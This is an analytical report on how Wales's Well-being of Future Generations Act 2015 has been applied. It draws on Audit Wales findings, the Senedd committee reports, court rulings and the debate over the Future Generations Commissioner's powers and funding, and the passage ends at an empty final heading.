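# How well Wales's Future Generations Act has worked, according to auditors and critics

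## What the Act requires and how it is meant to change decisions

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to take account of the long-term effects of what they do. The National Assembly for Wales, now called the Senedd or Welsh Parliament, passed the Act in 2015, and its main duties took effect in April 2016. The Act set seven national goals, created a Future Generations Commissioner, and gave the Auditor General for Wales the job of examining how public bodies apply it. People who have worked with the Act disagree about whether it has changed what public bodies do or only how they describe it. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the Senedd who took part in early scrutiny of the bill, warned that the Act risks being a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, on which he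 sat, called progress mixed in *Fit for the Future?* (2026) and said that rhetoric about the Act had too often failed to match the change people saw in their communities.

### From national goals to a council's budget

The Act starts with seven well-being goals, and its other requirements follow from them. Wales is to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. Some of these titles are misleading. "Resilient" refers mainly to wildlife and healthy ecosystems, and "prosperous" includes a low-carbon economy and fair work. The Act does not rank the goals.

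Section 3 requires each public body to "carry out sustainable development", which the Act defines as improving the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales through action aimed at the goals. As part of this, it must set and publish well-being objectives "designed to maximise its contribution to achieving each of the well-being goals". It must then take "all reasonable steps (in exercising its functions) to meet those objectives".

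The duty is stronger on setting objectives than on meeting them. Each body must design its objectives to "maximise" its contribution to the goals, though it writes those objectives itself. It must then take "all reasonable steps" to meet them, which is a weaker requirement, and the words in brackets limit it to the powers it already has. The duty also covers "each" goal. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) says that bodies must work towards all seven, including those outside their usual remit, so a fire authority cannot leave culture to the Arts Council.

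When a public body publishes its objectives, section 7 requires it to publish a statement explaining how they serve the goals, what steps it will take, when it expects to succeed, and how it "proposes to ensure that resources are allocated annually" for those steps. The body must explain its funding plan, but the Act does not reserve any share of its budget for the long term or for prevention. Every year the body must report its progress and review its objectives. If it finds that an objective is no longer appropriate, it must revise it and give its reasons.

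Ministers also issue statutory guidance, which the other bodies must take into account. The core volume of the Welsh Government's *Shared Purpose* (2016) distinguishes objectives, which describe long-term change, from steps, which are the actions that lead to that change and may be short-term. It urges bodies to set their objectives through the ordinary corporate plan and report on them in the ordinary annual report, because an organisation that puts its sustainability strategy in a separate document from its real priorities will fund the real priorities. The guidance also makes clear that bodies should not pick whichever objectives are easiest to meet.

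At every link the sustainable development principle governs how a body goes about its work. Under section 5, it must act in a manner which "seeks to ensure" that it meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. To do that it must take account of five things, which officials call the five ways of working:

- long-term thinking: balancing short-term needs against the need to safeguard the ability to meet long-term ones;
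- prevention: how "deploying resources to prevent problems occurring or getting worse" could help meet its own objectives or another body's;
- integration: how its objectives affect the goals, each other and the objectives of other bodies, especially where a step towards one objective damages another;
- collaboration: how working with others, or across its own departments, could help;
- involvement: the importance of involving people with an interest in the goals, who must reflect the diversity of the area.

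The phrases "seeks to ensure" and "take account of" create duties about how a public body reasons, so a body can meet both and still make a decision that future generations would regret.

The Welsh Ministers publish national indicators, currently 50, with milestones that set out what the figures should be by certain dates. They must also publish a yearly progress report and, within a year of each Senedd election, a report on future trends. The indicators describe Wales as a whole, and the Auditor General told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that public bodies need not take account of them when monitoring their own progress. The goals are therefore meant to shape a council's budget, but no rule obliges the council to show how its spending affects the national figures.

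### Who has to comply

*The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing from the Senedd's research service, counts 55 public bodies under the duty. They include the Welsh Ministers, local councils, health boards, fire and rescue authorities, national park authorities, the environmental body Natural Resources Wales, and national organisations such as Transport for Wales. Ministers added eight bodies in 2024. The total fell from 56 to 55 in March 2026, when the Welsh Government took its Centre for Digital Public Services back in-house. Bodies pay for compliance from their own budgets.

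The Act places no duty on private companies, charities or inspectorates. The Welsh Government believes inspectorates lack the strategic functions that would make the duty relevant. The Commissioner disagrees and has suggested adding Estyn, the schools inspectorate.

The Act also places a collective duty on public services boards, the local partnerships that bring public bodies together in each council area. Every board must include the council, the health board, the fire and rescue authority and Natural Resources Wales. It must also invite others, including the police, probation services, the Welsh Ministers and at least one body representing voluntary organisations. Each board assesses well-being in its area, publishes a local well-being plan within a year of each council election, and reports on the plan annually. It must ask for the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales's advice while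 drafting the plan and publish that advice with the final version. Neighbouring boards may merge. Minnis counts 13 boards in June 2026, including five merged boards that together cover 14 council areas, though the Commissioner put the total at 12 a month later.

In law a board is only its members acting jointly. It cannot hold funds or employ staff, so a member has to pay for anything in its plan that costs money. Denbighshire County Council told the Senedd committee that the boards were a "valuable concept" but had little ability to influence decisions, because bodies with funding generally make those decisions elsewhere. The Vale of Glamorgan Council complained that assessments and plans take up nearly half of each five-year cycle. The Welsh Government replied that members can pool money and staff if they choose, but conceded that pooling had met with "varying degrees of success". The Senedd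 Equality and Social Justice Committee agreed with the government that boards should use the powers they have before anyone gives them employees, since Wales already has too many overlapping partnerships.

### The Auditor General and the Commissioner

Two offices with different remits oversee how public bodies apply the Act. The Auditor General, who heads the public spending watchdog Audit Wales, must examine each public body covered by the Act at least once in each Senedd electoral cycle and report the results to the Senedd, and did so in 2020 and 2025. Section 15 of the Act limits the examination to how far a body has acted in accordance with the sustainable development principle when setting its objectives and taking steps to meet them. The examination does not cover whether those steps worked. Audit Wales has found this restrictive and asked the Senedd committee for a broader duty, which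 the committee supported.

The Commissioner's job is mainly to promote and advise. Under the general duty in section 18, the Commissioner must promote the sustainable development principle, act as a guardian for future generations, encourage public bodies to think further ahead, and monitor how far they are meeting their objectives. The Commissioner may carry out research, and must publish a report before each Senedd election on the improvements public bodies should make. The Commissioner may also open a section 20 review, a formal investigation that ends in recommendations. A body must publish its response, but it may decline to follow the recommendations if it has good reason or prefers another course. Ministers appoint the Commissioner for seven years after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker succeeded her in March 2023.

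Under the Act, the Auditor General examines how public bodies work and the Commissioner monitors what they achieve, but neither can overturn a body's decision. Both told the Senedd committee that their roles overlap and can confuse people. They have settled the boundary in a memorandum of understanding. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, said that someone designing the duties from scratch would not necessarily divide them this way.

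### One decision, followed through the chain

Suppose a council spends £500,000 a year on preventing falls among frail older people. Its staff visit homes, fit handrails and run balance classes. The council has a well-being objective that older residents should stay independent for longer. It justifies that objective mainly by the goal of a healthier Wales, and its published statement lists the falls service as one of the steps to meet it. Midway through the year, adult social care is heading for a £500,000 overspend. If the same gap recurs next year, ending the service would cover it.

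Suppose officers estimate that each year of the service saves £600,000 in later care costs, spread evenly over the following five years. On those figures the service more than pays for itself, but the council has to find £500,000 now and saves only £120,000 in the first of those years.

Long-term thinking requires councillors to look past next year's accounts to the care bills that would follow if more people fell. Prevention requires them to consider the £600,000. Under integration, they must recognise that closing the service would damage the independence objective, while leaving the overspend uncovered may mean fewer care packages for people who need help today. They must also consider the effect on the health board, which would treat the broken hips. Collaboration means exploring whether the board might share the cost. Involvement means consulting the people who use the service and those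 waiting for care, preferably before the decision is nearly final.

The Act does not require a form for each decision. The formal record is the statement the council published with its objectives and its annual progress report. If the council ends the service, it will have to report on independence among older people without having kept up one of the steps it promised. If it revises the objective, it will have to explain why. According to the volume of the Welsh Government's *Shared Purpose* (2016) written for individual bodies, a body complies only when it can demonstrate that it took the principle into account, which is a practical reason to keep good records.

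After considering all this, the council may choose either option. According to the same guidance, money, staff and time are always limited, and bodies may weigh other matters besides the five ways of working. The principle also covers present needs, including the urgent needs of a person waiting for a care package. The Act contains no formula for weighing that person's needs against those of someone who will be old in 2060. A council can close the service and still comply fully, provided it has worked through the considerations and can still argue that it is taking all reasonable steps towards its objective. If it closes the service without considering them, it has broken its duty, even if closure was the wiser choice.

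The Welsh Sports Association told the Senedd committee that decision-makers too often respond to short-term pressure by cutting services that the law does not require but that have long-term benefits.

### Four levels of effect

Since either choice can be lawful, a body's compliance does not prove that the Act made a difference. Evidence about the Act is easier to understand when sorted by how deep the claimed effect goes.

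| Level of effect | What it would look like in the invented council | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Reports describe the falls service as "preventative" and cite the well-being goals | The wording of plans and reports before and after the Act |
| Planning and procedure | Officers work through the five ways of working before councillors choose, and the objectives sit in the corporate plan | Audits, committee papers, interviews with staff |
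| Individual decisions | Councillors keep a service that they would otherwise have closed | Records or testimony showing that the Act tipped the choice |
| Budgets and outcomes | Spending moves towards prevention year after year, and fewer people fall | Accounts and statistics, with other causes ruled out |

An effect at one level does not guarantee an effect at the next. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned the Senedd committee of "future-generations washing", in which bodies adopt the Act's vocabulary without changing what they do. Better procedure can also leave decisions unchanged if officers complete the analysis after the decision has been made.

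Proof also gets harder to find further down the table. It is easy to check whether a corporate plan mentions prevention. To show that the Act saved a service, one has to know what councillors would have done without it, and several witnesses, including Howe, told the committee that such causal links are difficult to establish. Effects on outcomes are even harder to prove, because the pandemic, Brexit and rising living costs all affected Wales during the Act's first decade. The Act's own reporting system helps little, because the Auditor General's examinations mostly cover planning and procedure, and the national indicators track outcomes without identifying their causes. The Act provides no routine source of evidence about its effect on individual decisions, which is the most disputed question.

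## What auditors and Senedd committees found inside public bodies

The fullest evidence on how public bodies apply the Act comes from the Auditor General, whose staff read the bodies' internal documents and interview their officers. In *No time to lose* (April 2025), Audit Wales' report on the Act's first decade, the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, found that the Act was changing conversations, influencing longer-term planning and affecting some day-to-day decisions. But some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought, and he concluded that it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended".

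### How the auditors gathered their evidence

Audit Wales' earlier report, *So, what's different?* (2020), drew on 71 examinations that Crompton's staff carried out across the 44 bodies then under the Act. The auditors looked at particular steps that bodies were taking towards their objectives, in fields such as waste, leisure services and employment. Public bodies and other interested groups had asked them to avoid "a focus on compliance and consistency", so the auditors developed their method with the bodies to be audited and tested it in nine pilots. Each body then drew up its own actions in response to the findings. Crompton wrote that his main aim in those early years was to help bodies learn and improve.

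Between 2020 and 2025 the auditors examined how each body set its well-being objectives and checked the evidence behind its published statement. To judge the steps each body then took, they mostly added questions about the five ways of working to wider audits, on subjects like affordable housing, cancer services, and walking and cycling. The 2025 verdict drew on about 200 audit reports, covering the original 44 bodies and four corporate joint committees, which plan transport and development for whole regions. The next round will include the eight bodies that ministers added in 2024.

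Audit Wales acknowledges that even this work covers only a small fraction of what public bodies do. The auditors also did not compare Welsh bodies with similar bodies that the Act does not cover, so they had little way of telling what difference the Act had made. Because their method changed, comparing their 2020 and 2025 findings gives only a rough guide to progress.

| Way of working | Findings in 2020 | Findings in 2025 |
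|---|---|---|
| Long-term thinking | Many bodies had thought about the long term, but few used forecasts or scenarios | Objectives generally looked well ahead, but most councils had not analysed long-term demand |
| Prevention | Bodies thought preventatively but struggled to redirect their core budgets | Bodies were still struggling, and immediate pressures were squeezing prevention |
| Integration | Bodies could describe links between goals but missed chances to act on them | Bodies thought more about wider benefits but lacked processes to deliver them |
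| Collaboration | Many good examples, often with too narrow a range of partners | Strong in a crisis, mixed on complex long-running problems |
| Involvement | Bodies consulted people more often than they involved them | Wide variation, with no clear overall trend |

Crompton concluded in 2020 that public bodies could show they were applying the sustainable development principle but had to improve on all five ways of working. His 2025 verdict is harsher, although the underlying findings are similar and, on integration, somewhat better. Expectations had probably risen. In 2020 most bodies had published their first objectives only three years before, and the auditors were deliberately balancing support with challenge. By 2025 Crompton was looking for results, and several barriers he had described in 2020, including short-term funding, were still there.

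### From objectives to budgets

Most bodies now put their well-being objectives in their main corporate strategy, as the statutory guidance recommends. In 2017 some had added them to their existing corporate objectives. The Commissioner's office found at the time that the new objectives "largely resemble the corporate objectives they would have set prior to 2017". Including the objectives in the corporate strategy makes them more likely to affect decisions, but does not change their content. In 2025 the auditors still could not always tell whether the Act had changed what bodies were aiming for.

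Some bodies' objectives, particularly in the health service, seemed unconnected to their main planning, and in some cases nobody had reviewed or monitored them for some time. The auditors wondered whether these objectives had "sat on the shelf". When the auditors first visited the corporate joint committees in 2022, some of the people they met seemed unaware of their duties under the Act. Only two of the four committees published objectives by the legal deadline.

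The Welsh Government is responsible for the Act and is also subject to it. Ministers set their objectives while turning an election mandate into a programme for government. When the auditors asked how ministers had applied the sustainable development principle in that process, the government did not provide clear supporting evidence, and the auditors could not reach an overall assessment. Crompton called this regrettable, because other bodies look to the government to demonstrate best practice. The lack of clear evidence does not show that ministers ignored future generations, but the government did not meet the standard of proof that its own guidance sets for other bodies.

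The duty has even less effect when objectives need money. The auditors often found that bodies had not considered what their objectives would require over the medium and longer term. Many councils had digital strategies without costs attached, and most public bodies had not fully assessed the cost of reaching net zero by 2030. Few councils fully understood how they would close their budget gaps beyond the next two years. Six of the seven health boards had deficits so large that they could not produce a three-year plan for 2024 to 2027 that the government would approve, so they worked from annual plans. Looking for savings one year at a time makes a service that repays its cost over five years look like a loss.

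The Vale of Glamorgan Council did better. It updated its financial strategy alongside its corporate plan, began aligning its programme for changing services with that plan, and set aside some of its reserves to support its well-being objectives. This is close to what the Act was meant to achieve, and the council did it under the same law and funding system as its neighbours. The auditors did not establish whether it then spent its money differently.

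Bodies also found it hard to tell whether their plans were working. They typically measured activities and outputs, and some had set no specific measures for their objectives. For example, a council cannot tell whether fewer people are falling by counting the handrails it fits. The government's own targets have the same problem. Its NHS performance framework for 2024-25 concentrated on a 62-day target for cancer services and contained no measures of how many people get cancer, die of it or survive it. According to Audit Wales, 38% of cancers in Wales each year are preventable, yet the government had no coherent strategy for preventing cancer and other major conditions. Crompton wrote that this raised significant questions about the Act's impact across the NHS.

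The Welsh Government (2026) has since accepted a recommendation for mandatory training on the Act for staff responsible for "corporate areas of change". Training should help officials who do not understand their duties, but it will do less for a finance director who understands them and has to balance the budget by March.

### Where the money went

Spending is a harder test than planning because a body that intends to prevent problems will eventually have to pay for prevention. The auditors compared spending in 2014-15, just before the Act, with the latest figures they had, adjusting for inflation.

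| Service | Change in real terms from 2014-15 | Final year |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and other secondary care | up 39% | 2022-23 |
| GPs, dentists and other primary care | roughly flat | 2022-23 |
| Council social services for children and families | up 48% | 2023-24 |
| Council social services for older people | up 25% | 2023-24 |
| Schools | up 8% | 2023-24 |
| Trading standards and consumer protection | down 20% | 2023-24 |
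| Libraries | down 30% | 2023-24 |
| Community safety | down 36% | 2023-24 |

Primary care is where people get routine checks, immunisations and help with conditions such as diabetes before they need a hospital, so the comparison with secondary care is striking. It is not exact, because health boards do not classify primary care spending consistently and often do not know its true cost. For the council sample, the auditors picked expensive services that had grown a lot and regulatory or preventative services that had shrunk a lot, so the table exaggerates the contrast across council spending as a whole.

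These figures are evidence of pressure and priorities, but they do not measure the Act's effect. Councils' core funding fell by 0.55% in real terms between 2014-15 and 2023-24, while demand for services they must provide by law kept growing. The number of children in care rose from 5,610 in 2015 to 7,200 in 2024, and spending on them rose by 74% in real terms. A council in that position may cut community safety whatever the Act requires it to consider. Without the Act, it might have cut more, or the same amount. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that the Act has generally shifted money towards prevention.

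The preventative services that did grow often relied on special funding. In Swansea, a regional partnership of health and care bodies paid for reablement, intensive help for people over 65 to regain their independence after an illness or a hospital stay. Swansea Council recorded a significant fall in the need for long-term care among 80% of those helped in a residential home and 60% of those helped in the community. Some would presumably have recovered anyway, but the results are encouraging. The money came from the Regional Integration Fund, a government fund that supports such projects for a limited time, after which local bodies are expected to take over the cost. Audit Wales found that they struggle to do so, and had warned of the same problem with the fund's predecessor in 2019.

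### Should the government ring-fence money for prevention?

Derek Walker, the Commissioner, recommended in 2025 that the Welsh Government ring-fence funding for prevention and increase it over time. Crompton did not insist on a ring-fence and asked the government to explore other methods as well. He wanted it to work out how much public bodies invest in prevention and what they get for it, build prevention into the budget process, protect preventive spending locally, and learn from work outside Wales.

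The government rejected both recommendations. According to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, the government said that earmarking money makes it harder for institutions to manage their own budgets, and that councils had repeatedly asked for more of their funding to come through the general grant. It also said that preventative spending was hard to separate from other spending. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible for the Act, told the committee that "a preventative way of working should influence every policy decision that you make".

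The argument about local control has some force against ring-fencing, but Crompton mostly recommended finding out what public bodies spend and encouraging them to spend it earlier. Ring-fencing does not create new money, so a council with a flat budget would have to cut something else to pay for a protected prevention fund, perhaps care packages that people need now. It would also have a reason to relabel existing services as preventative.

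The committee did not accept that prevention is too hard to isolate, and it asked the next government to reconsider. By 2020 ministers and the Commissioner had agreed a four-tier definition of prevention, from primary prevention to acute spending. Walker wanted every public body to use it to map its spending. The government accepted this only in principle, because a single method might not suit such different services. The accountancy body CIPFA and the Health Foundation, a charity, are working with councils in England and Wales to test whether preventative spending can be measured reliably.

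The Regional Integration Fund is a partial trial of the idea, since it already sets aside money for prevention in health and social care. It has started useful services, but health boards and councils have not reshaped their core budgets as a result. This suggests that a ring-fence would have to last much longer than a typical grant to have the effect Walker wants.

### What the Senedd committees added

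The Senedd's Public Accounts Committee followed up the 2020 findings with an inquiry, *Barriers to the successful Implementation of the Well-Being of Future Generations*, and reported in March 2021. It called for a simpler set of partnerships between public bodies and a full review of how the Act was working early in the next Senedd term. Sophie Howe, then Commissioner, welcomed the report in *Welsh Government must do more to implement Well-being of Future Generations Act* (2021) and agreed that the Act required a change of culture. The Senedd was slow to follow the advice, and its Equality and Social Justice Committee did not start taking evidence until May 2025, a year before the next election. That committee found the complicated set of partnerships largely unchanged.

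That committee received 59 written submissions, questioned witnesses on five days and heard from nearly 350 citizens. Its March 2026 report largely agreed with Crompton's, finding good practice in places but little change across the system. The committee drew on his work and endorsed all four of his recommendations, so its report is not wholly independent confirmation. It went further than he had on prevention, calling the failure to embed it throughout decision-making the most pressing challenge for the Act. Jenny Rathbone, the committee's chair, said in the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) that public bodies were "still reaching for short-term fixes". The committee also wanted stronger legal powers for the Commissioner.

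Few of the citizens who gave evidence to the inquiry knew much about the Act, though they liked its aims once somebody explained them. They said the best test of it was whether public bodies listened to them and included them in decisions. Some praised Swansea Council and a volunteer-led network in Torfaen, but described these as exceptions. More often they felt that consultations were tokenistic and that officials ignored them on housing, the environment and local services. One participant said the council listened only on minor matters, "like picking benches for a park".

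Residents may complain that nobody listened when a council involved them properly but still approved a housing estate they opposed. Research on how public bodies behave helps to distinguish such complaints from those of people who were never given a hearing. Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that involvement was an especially weak part of the Act's implementation. Her research found that bodies had made "no change" or only "simple changes" to the way they involve people, and had failed to include affected communities in planning, decisions and evaluation. The Institute of Welsh Affairs analysed public bodies' well-being strategies and found that involvement and integration were the ways of working they applied least often.

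This contrasts with what public bodies had told Audit Wales. When asked how they had used the five ways of working to set their first objectives, they tended to give examples of collaboration, involvement or integration. They were probably using the word "involvement" for what they had always done. Most councils described engaging the public, but the auditors could not always see how this differed from earlier consultations. Under the Act's guidance, involvement means bringing people in early enough to help define the problem, and keeping them involved through to evaluation. Conwy County Borough Council did something like this with its family centres, where families helped to decide the location, the services and how staff would measure success.

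The audits support a milder version of the Institute of Welsh Affairs' warning about "future-generations washing". They contain many examples of new language with little action to support it, such as objectives that nobody monitors and links between goals that exist mainly on paper. In 2020 the auditors warned against "retrofitting or cosmetic alignment". But they did not find that bodies were using the Act's language to disguise what they were doing, and sincere plans that run out of money can produce much the same evidence.

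### How much could any law have done?

Defenders of the Act say it had a very hard first decade. It took effect during public spending cuts, followed by the pandemic, high inflation and long hospital waiting lists. Public bodies also have to plan around funding that comes one year at a time. Councils learn their funding settlement late in the budget process, and some grants arrive late in the year and must be spent quickly. Citizens told the committee that this encouraged waste. The Welsh Government said that it wanted to give more certainty but that the timing of UK budgets and elections limited what it could promise.

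Ministers also point to changes that don't show up in the spending figures. In its response to the Commissioner's 2025 report, the Welsh Government said that public bodies had set up sustainable development teams and new decision-making processes based on the five ways of working. Hutt told the committee that the Act's founders had expected it to need a 20-year programme. She said she was proud of the Act but "not content with the outcomes".

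This defence explains the budget figures better than it explains the planning failures. A body does not need a larger grant to publish its objectives on time, review them annually or record how it chose them. Good measurement does take staff time, and Crompton has warned that bodies with tight budgets will be tempted to skimp on it. But he also found that practice varied within sectors, where organisations face broadly similar pressures, so some of the difference must come from how they are run.

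The health service's revenue funding rose by 30% in real terms between 2014-15 and 2023-24, far more than councils received, but Crompton still singled it out as having "some way to go" in applying the Act. Over the same years, the combined annual deficit of the health bodies that overspent grew from £55 million to £183 million. The extra money was absorbed by treating people who were already ill, so health bodies could not invest it in prevention.

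## Whether the Act is vague, toothless or costly

Tight budgets and weak planning explain much of what the auditors found, but some critics blame the law itself. They say its duties are too vague to break, nobody can enforce them, and complying with them uses up time and money. Many of these critics support the Act's aims.

### Are the duties too vague to break?

Mick Antoniw, the Labour member who feared a "tick-box exercise", is a former counsel general, the Welsh Government's chief legal adviser. *Future generations law 'lacks teeth and funding'* (Haines, 2025) reports his comments at a Senedd hearing on 23 June 2025. He said the Act began as a sustainability bill, but nobody could define sustainability, so its sponsors came up with "future generations", a term he thought might be "equally nebulous". The Act does define sustainable development, but broadly enough to cover almost everything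 a public body does.

In 2019 parents relied on the Act in the High Court to challenge Neath Port Talbot council's decision to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School, which they argued would damage the community. They needed permission for a judicial review, which at that stage depends only on whether the case is arguable, and Mrs Justice Lambert refused it. According to the BBC's *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*, she said the Act prescribed a "high-level target duty" that was "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and applied to a class of people rather than to individuals, so judicial review was the wrong way to enforce it. Rhodri Williams QC, the campaigners' barrister, concluded that the Act was "virtually useless" to anyone who wanted to challenge a public body.

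The council's barristers describe the ruling differently. Their chambers, 11KBW (2019), reported that the court assumed in the claimant's favour that she could sue under the Act, but refused permission because the council had met its obligations. The BBC also reported that the judge found the closure consistent with the council's published objectives. If the barristers are right, the judge's much-quoted remark did not decide the case. Sophie Howe, then Commissioner, pointed out that a ruling at such an early stage would not set a precedent, which was one of her reasons for not intervening.

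Powys County Council's *Llanfihangel Rhydithon C.P. School and Judicial Review* (2022) reports that in June 2022 Mrs Justice Steyn refused permission for a judicial review in another school closure case and rejected an argument based on the Act. Derek Walker, the current Commissioner, told the Senedd committee in 2025 that, as far as he knew, none of the "very few attempts" to use the Act had obtained permission.

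Caer Smyth, a law lecturer at Cardiff University, thinks the courts could still enforce parts of the Act. She told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that judges could review whether a body had taken account of the five ways of working, or of ministers' statutory guidance. These duties are procedural, and judges have long enforced similar ones in the rules on environmental impact assessment. In *Hope-Bearing Legislation?*, Stokes and Smyth (2024) describe the duty to set and publish objectives as clear-cut, because a body has either published them or not. The duty to take "all reasonable steps" is looser, and a court would probably intervene only if a body had behaved irrationally. But the judge could measure the body's conduct against its own published statement of its steps.

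On this reading, a resident would have the best chance against the hypothetical council if it had closed its falls service without considering later care costs, because judges let the decision-maker choose how much weight to give each consideration. Even if the resident won, the council might only have to decide again, and it could still close the service after doing the analysis properly.

Smyth's argument fits the wording of the Act, but no claimant had got far enough by 2025 to test it at a full hearing. Critics are right that the goals are vague, but the procedural duties are much less so.

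Vague duties also cause problems outside court. Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee in November 2025 that public bodies had set nearly 300 well-being objectives and 2,200 steps, with different targets and timescales. He wants a common framework in which each body links its objectives to the national indicators and states its deadlines, resources and measures of success. Section 7 already requires deadlines and funding plans, so part of the problem seems to be that some bodies follow the existing rule badly. Jane Davidson, the former minister who proposed the legislation, would keep the Act's wording but agree firm definitions of the five ways of working, so that a body cannot pick the meaning of "prevention" that suits it.

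### What a section 20 review can do

The Commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review. Howe believes that members of the Senedd added it while the bill was going through. It works as follows:

1. The Commissioner chooses one or more public bodies and examines how far they are taking account of the long-term effects of what they do. The Commissioner must have regard to anything the Auditor General has already found about them.
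2. The bodies must hand over the information the Commissioner asks for, unless another law forbids it.
3. The Commissioner may recommend changes to the steps a body is taking, or to how it sets and pursues its objectives.
4. The Commissioner must publish a report and send it to the Welsh Ministers.
5. The body must publish a response. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and say what it will do instead, as *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 and the Public Trust Doctrine* (2017) explains.

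The National Assembly for Wales set no penalty for ignoring recommendations made under section 20. Walker called the power to make them "not a strong power", though it is the strongest he has.

Howe completed two reviews, and the first, on how public bodies buy goods and services, has the clearer result. She told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee in June 2025 that most of her recommendations went into the Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023. Because the review power cannot compel anyone, changing a law is a substantial achievement, although Howe was judging her own work and other people contributed to the legislation. She also said it was too early to know whether the new law had changed what public bodies buy.

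In 2022 Howe reviewed the Welsh Government itself. Her office held more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and others. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Review into how Welsh Government implements the Well-being of Future Generations Act* found pride and enthusiasm among officials, but some had little detailed understanding of how to apply the law. It also found that the government's success so far owed more to leadership and commitment than to its routine processes. Howe's only recommendation was that the government publish an improvement plan with timescales and report on it every year.

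The government produced a plan, and Walker's staff still meet officials every few months to discuss it. When Walker summarised the outcome for the committee, its chair said it sounded "a bit woolly". Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, replied that new laws and policies now reflected the Act more often and that the government's sustainable development team was growing. Howe credited the government with better training but called its latest update "vanilla at best". She had finished the review too late in her term to follow it up herself, so she would like the law to require a formal check two or three years after each review.

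Howe also said that threatening a review was sometimes enough. She would offer advice first, then threaten a review if a department ignored the advice or only pretended to take it. She said the government changed its approach to transport after one such threat. This is plausible, since few officials want months of scrutiny followed by public criticism, but it relies on Howe's own account. Calvin Jones, an environmental economist, told the committee that both commissioners had been reluctant to name and shame because they feared that public bodies would start treating them as auditors and ticking boxes.

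The threat of a review is also less effective if nobody expects the Commissioner to carry one out. Walker had been in office for more than three years when he announced his first, Project Ynni (*ynni* means energy), in July 2026. The project covers six councils and the four corporate joint committees, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Review of energy policy and decision-making in Wales*. It examines how they can use their land, planning duties, investments and purchasing to speed up renewable energy and bring more of the benefits to local people. Evidence sessions were due to begin in November 2026, with findings due between April and June 2027. A researcher from the Institute of Welsh Affairs is doing most of the analysis. The institute had told the Senedd committee that commissioners rarely used section 20 and that it was unclear whether the reviews had changed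 anything.

Money is the main reason for the gap between reviews. Walker said he would hold one every six months if he could, but he had lost five members of staff. His office used to save reserves for the years in which it planned a review, but new accounting rules stopped this. Outside these reviews, the Commissioner can only advise, and ministers may decline his advice, including his November 2026 call for a pause on AI data centres.

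### Persuasion or enforcement

Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, told the committee that ministers had made an "intentional policy choice" not to give people legally enforceable rights. Davidson defends that choice. She sees the Act as a constitutional framework and thinks penalties belong in laws on particular subjects, such as the environment or health. She argued that if the Act carried penalties, every campaign would want to add one for its own cause.

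Howe makes the more practical objection that a court could order the government to revise its policy assessments, but officials might then just tick the box "in a more effective way". The Auditor General also favoured encouraging cultural change over stronger enforcement. Brousseau-Navarro compared applying the Act to learning to swim, which few people can do from a manual. She warned that a system of sanctions could use up the money her office now spends on advice.

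Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, warned the committee that Israel's commissioner for future generations had considerable powers, including the ability to delay legislation, and that the post was scrapped after a single term. A body that obstructs politicians gives them a reason to abolish it. But this is one case from a different political system, and a weak office is also at risk if ministers can underfund it.

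Environmental groups no longer think persuasion is enough. Wales Environment Link, a network of such groups, said advice was important in the Act's first years, while public bodies were getting used to their duties, but that the approach must now change. Climate Cymru, a climate campaign, wants citizens to be able to challenge decisions that harm future generations. Food Sense Wales, which works on food policy, pointed to failed attempts to use the Act against planning decisions on fast-food outlets.

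Public bodies disagree about how the Act should be enforced. The Welsh NHS Confederation, the Vale of Glamorgan Council and witnesses from Natural Resources Wales and Public Health Wales preferred the collaborative approach, though these bodies have an obvious interest in avoiding lawsuits. But the Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils, complained that the Act "does not spell out any consequences" for decisions that fail to advance the goals. Mary Ann Brocklesby, the leader of Monmouthshire council, wanted the Commissioner to challenge government more.

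Ten years of persuasion have produced limited change, which makes that approach harder to defend. Enforcement is limited too, because judges can enforce only the duties the Act contains. Walker suggested borrowing from the Welsh Language Commissioner, who can hold bodies to specific legal standards. Citizens could then ask a court whether a council had met a standard. Someone would first have to write standards that suit both a national park and a hospital, and the Welsh language model also needs a tribunal to hear appeals.

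### What the committee proposed in March 2026

The Senedd committee found views on enforcement "fairly evenly split". It recommended that the next government strengthen accountability and "consider" letting the Commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. It feared that going much further would damage the Commissioner's relationship with public bodies.

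This would deal with one objection in the Cymer Afan case. If the Act protects a class of people, many of them not yet born, the Commissioner is the natural person to sue on their behalf, as their official guardian. The duties would still be vague, so the Commissioner would have the best chance of winning where a body had plainly skipped a required step. Howe suggested a narrower power, which would let the Commissioner ask a court to enforce recommendations that a body had failed to follow after a section 20 review. A judge would find it easier to decide whether a body had done something specific than whether it had made Wales more resilient. But this power would turn the Commissioner's advice into something close to an order, and Howe herself said it was no panacea.

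Either power would cost money that the office does not have. The committee called it "unacceptable" that a technical accounting problem was obstructing section 20 reviews, and asked ministers to solve it before the election. It also wanted the government to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner, with the law in place by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor.

Ministers currently set the budget of an office that investigates them. Howe said she had once argued with the government over having to ask it for money for reviews, an arrangement she called "absolutely bonkers". The committee's proposal to move the budget to the Senedd would remove that conflict of interest, though the Senedd could also decide to spend less. This is the most straightforward of the committee's proposals to justify, since it does not depend on how the courts interpret the Act.

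### Is it worth the money?

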